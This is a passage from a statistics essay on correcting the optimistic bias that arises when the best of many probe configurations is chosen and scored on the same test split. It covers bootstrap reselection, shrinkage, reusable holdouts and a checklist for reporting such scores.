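If new texts are available, researchers can freeze the winning probe and score it once on them. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) call an untouched second set the simplest way to avoid the bias in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. At an accuracy of 0.75, about 800 independent texts give a 95% interval of ±0.03. The winner may not be the best of the 96 probes, but its score on the new texts will be unbiased.

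The new texts may also be harder than the old ones. To check, the authors can score the other 95 configurations on the new texts. This can't bias the result because the winner is already fixed. If all 96 scores fall by about the same amount, the new texts are harder. If the winner's score falls much more than the average, the winner was probably lucky the first time.

Halving the old test set requires no new labels. A program picks the best of the 96 configurations on 100 of the 200 texts and scores it on the other 100. This works only if the program chooses afresh from the complete list. Authors who already know that layer 20 won on all 200 texts gain nothing by keeping layer 20 and scoring it on one half, because they already used those texts to choose it. On average, its score on a random half is too high by the same amount as its score on the whole set, which is 0.024 in the earlier example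 with 96 equally good configurations and a correlation of 0.9. Using half the texts also raises the score's standard error from 0.031 to 0.043.

Knowing the old result can also bias a new choice. Authors might leave out layers that did badly on the full test set, or redraw the halves until layer 20 scores best again. They can guard against this by including every original configuration and averaging over many random splits.

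Swapping the two halves and averaging the two scores, a method called cross-fitting, recovers some of the lost precision. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested cross-fitting in simulated experiments that compare treatments, such as two versions of a web page. It removed nearly all the bias when the treatments were equally good, but its confidence intervals could be too narrow in small samples.

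Rerunning the study with nested cross-validation uses the labelled texts more efficiently than a single split. With five folds in each loop, 96 configurations need about 2,400 fits, which take little compute if the authors saved the activations. The rerun has to include everything they originally tried. If they tested nine prompt wordings and kept only the best one, a rerun with only that wording omits part of the selection.

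### Correcting a list of scores

Authors who have only the 96 test scores can use the order-statistic correction by McLatchie and Vehtari. It compares the winner's lead with the lead that luck would produce among equally good candidates. They measure each model against a baseline model, and for a probe search the median configuration can serve as that baseline:

1. Find the median of the K test scores.
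2. Estimate the spread from the scores above the median, as σ̂ = √((2/K) Σ (score − median)²).
3. Multiply σ̂ by m(K), the expected maximum from the optimism formula.
4. If the winner's lead over the median is smaller than the result, treat the lead as luck.

Using only the upper half keeps a few poor early layers from inflating the spread. The method also doesn't need a separate estimate of the correlation between scores, because shared noise moves the median too.

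Suppose the median is 0.750 and σ̂ is 0.012. With 96 configurations, luck alone would give the best one a lead over the median of about 0.012 × 2.56 = 0.031. If the best score is 0.775, its lead is only 0.025, so there is no reason to think the winner is better than a typical configuration. Subtracting 0.031 from the best score gives 0.744, close to the median.

McLatchie and Vehtari subtract 1.5 times this amount when they correct a search that adds predictors to a model one at a time. The factor comes from one earlier example in which cross-validated scores and true performance were negatively correlated. They call it a heuristic and also try factors of 1 and 2. There is no obvious reason to use 1.5 for fixed probes on a separate test split. Doing so here would give a corrected score of 0.729, well below that of the typical configuration.

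The method also assumes that the candidates are equally good. If they aren't, some of the spread in their scores reflects real differences, and subtracting the whole expected lead removes real quality along with luck. In the earlier example where true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.03, the winner scored 0.857 on average and had a true accuracy of 0.802. Subtracting the whole expected lead would give 0.750. McLatchie and Vehtari avoid some of this overcorrection by leaving leads above a cutoff uncorrected, but this can also leave some luck in the score.

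Shrinkage is better suited to this case. Berman and colleagues describe a version that moves each score towards the average:

corrected score = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) · (score − average)

Here s² is the noise variance of one score and τ² is the variance of the true accuracies, which the author estimates by subtracting s² from the variance of the observed scores. In the example, the fraction is 0.49 and the corrected score is 0.802, which matches the winner's true accuracy. The match is close because the example satisfies the formula's assumptions of independent noise and normally distributed accuracies. If the noise is correlated, s² should include only the part that differs between configurations. Shrinkage can also lower a winner's score too much when the winner really is much better than the rest.

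### Repeating the selection in a bootstrap

If the authors saved each probe's output on each test text, they can estimate the bias with fewer assumptions. A bootstrap draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement. The method by Tsamardinos and colleagues repeats the choice of winner in every sample:

1. Draw 200 texts with replacement from the 200 test texts. Some appear more than once, and about 73 don't appear at all.
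2. Score all 96 configurations on the drawn texts and pick the best.
3. Score that configuration on the texts that were not drawn.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

The left-out texts play no part in that round's choice, so the choice doesn't inflate the winner's score on them. No probe needs retraining, and the method works with AUROC as well as accuracy. If one configuration wins every round, the average is close to its original test score. If the texts come in groups, such as several answers to one question, the program should draw whole groups.

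Tsamardinos and colleagues designed the method for cross-validated predictions, and in their experiments its bias was similar to that of nested cross-validation. Its estimate, like a nested one, describes the whole search rather than one configuration. The estimate may be slightly low, because each round's configuration is chosen using fewer distinct texts than in the original search.

*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (Karim, 2026) presents a version that produces a confidence interval for the reported winner's advantage over a fixed competitor. The paper studies scores that predict survival from a patient's other illnesses. Researchers often build several such scores, keep the best, and claim that it improves on a standard one. Karim's procedure refits every candidate on each resample and selects the best again, while the standard score stays fixed. It then estimates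 how much the winner's performance on the resample overstates its performance on the original data, and shifts the interval down by the average overstatement.

Karim simulated 1,000 datasets of 150 patients for each number of equally good candidates. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the true value.

| Candidates | No correction | Correction for the winner alone | Correction that repeats the selection |
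|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The middle column is the closest match to an ordinary interval around a test-set winner. Karim's candidates were fitted and scored on the same patients, so an uncorrected interval fails even when there is only one candidate. Probes are scored on texts they weren't trained on, so they have only the selection problem, which neither the middle column nor an ordinary interval corrects for.

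More data didn't solve that problem. With 20 equally good candidates, coverage in the middle column was 0.78 with 100 patients and 0.79 with 300, and it hadn't recovered even with 2,000. A larger sample reduces the overstatement, but it narrows the interval at the same rate. A probe builder with thousands of test texts may therefore overstate the score only slightly and still report an interval that excludes the true score too often.

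The interval that ignores selection also led to false claims of improvement. With 100 candidates and no real advantage over the standard score, it showed an advantage in 30% of simulations instead of the intended 2.5%. Repeating the selection reduced this to 7%, still nearly three times the intended rate.

### When correction does harm

Karim's experiments on real survey data show that the correction isn't always worth making. With 20 candidates of naturally varying quality and 1,200 patients, the interval computed without accounting for selection had coverage of 0.96, while the interval computed by repeating the selection had 0.91. With 20 candidates chosen to be nearly equal, coverage was 0.84 without the correction and 0.92 with it.

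Guan also found that a correction can overshoot. Guan's method splits the data into folds, picks the best model on each fold, and measures how much worse that model does on the other folds. Because a single fold is noisier than the full sample, the method divides the average drop by the square root of the number of folds before applying it to the full-sample score. With five cross-validation folds, this raised the estimated error in the earlier simulation with uninformative features from 45.6% to 49.4%, close to the true 50%. With ten informative features, it raised the estimate from 7.1% to 9.9%, above the true error of 9%. In another simulation, with 40 samples and 1,000 random features, it raised the estimated error of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 42.5% to 52.1%, when the true error was again 50%.

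Berman and colleagues found the same pattern across several methods. When two treatments were equal or nearly equal, a bootstrap that drew very small samples overcorrected, producing estimates below the true value. When one treatment was clearly better, the uncorrected score usually had the smallest error, because correcting it added noise and removed almost no bias. They recommend leaving the score uncorrected when the treatments differ by 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes. With 50 people per treatment, that difference is four standard errors.

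The same reasoning applies to the gap between configurations measured on the same texts. Mean pooling's lead in Rathmayr and colleagues' hallucination study needs no correction, but the best layer's lead does when all layers score about the same. Researchers can tell which case applies by resampling the texts, because a clear winner stays ahead across resamples.

### Test sets that many papers reuse

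Researchers can count the configurations they tried, but not what they learned from other papers that used the same test set. Someone who starts a probe at layer 16 because that layer scored best in an earlier paper is using that paper's test results. Dwork and colleagues (2015) designed a "reusable holdout" for repeated use. It returns the training score when the training and holdout scores are close, and otherwise returns the holdout score with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns little about the particular examples in the holdout.

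In theory, the damage from reusing a test set depends on the feedback each submission gets. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares two cases. If every submission gets an accurate score and can influence the next one, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If a leaderboard tracks only the best score so far, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions requires a test set ten times as large in the first case and twice as large in the second.

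Early evidence from real benchmarks suggested that reusing test sets caused little overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) explains that most of the drop came from a change in the images rather than from years of reuse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes similar evidence from over 100 competitions on Kaggle, a data-science platform, where final rankings on separate data showed little sign of overfitting to the public leaderboard.

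Probe benchmarks may be less robust to test-set reuse than ImageNet. ImageNet's standard evaluation set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.002, compared with 0.031 for 200 texts. According to earlier work cited in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, having many classes also limits how much reuse can inflate a score, and most probes have only two. However, choosing the best of several models is less likely to reward luck when the models make similar predictions, and this should also hold for probes on neighbouring layers.

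Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on test data directly by training 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. For each run, they drew new splits, trained 30 configurations, and calculated the selection penalty. The penalty was zero in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 41% on MNIST-1D, a small benchmark of digit-like signals, but only 13% on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases. Almost all the zeros occurred because the same configuration scored best on both splits.

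In 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average penalty was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The models' ranking also barely changed when all of them were tuned on test data. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is less harmful than its reputation suggests, and they urge researchers to report it openly.

That conclusion is reasonable for comparisons where every model gets the same search, as in their experiments. It is weaker for a probe's absolute score, because selecting on test data always raises the score, whereas noise between runs averages out over repeated experiments. The ranking may also change if one paper tries 480 configurations and another tries two.

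Benchmarks that publish several scores per model could be more vulnerable than those that publish only an average. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models, then combining them into a final entry. When the attacker saw an average score only if it set a new record, the final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. The figure rose to 95% when the attacker saw separate task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. Papers that list the AUROC for each dataset in a collection of ten deception datasets provide similar detail. But the attack was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary research.

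Test questions can also leak into a language model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models reproduce complete test questions and answers that weren't in the prompt. A probe's score on memorised texts may not carry over to new ones, even if the probe's builder used the test split only once.

### Reporting the maximum as an upper bound

A test-set maximum is useful when the authors label it as one and report it beside the test score of the configuration chosen on development data. The difference between the two scores, called the selection penalty, is how much a better choice could have added on those test texts. Authors without a development split can instead report the bootstrap estimate beside the maximum, labeled as an estimate.

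The maximum is also good evidence against a method. Suppose the best of 96 new probes scores 0.74 on the test split, while an existing monitor, fixed beforehand, scores 0.80. Choosing the best probe on the test split biases its score upward, yet the score is still below the monitor's, so the authors can report that the new probes did worse without correcting the 0.74.

The label should be specific, for example "highest of 96 test scores, chosen on the test split". This score is an upper bound on how the 96 probes did on those texts, but they can score higher on other texts if the test split happened to be hard. An ordinary confidence interval around this score would be misleading, for the reason Karim's simulation illustrates.

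A paper that reports a probe's score should state:

- how many configurations the authors tried, including abandoned layers, readouts, penalties and prompt wordings
- which data they used to choose among them, and whether those data share source items with the test split
- the rule for ties and near-ties, and whether they wrote it down before seeing test scores
- the score at every layer they tried, on the development split and, if they computed it, on the test split
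- the test score of the configuration chosen on development data and, if they computed it, the labelled test maximum
- how many times they looked at test results, including for earlier versions of the probe
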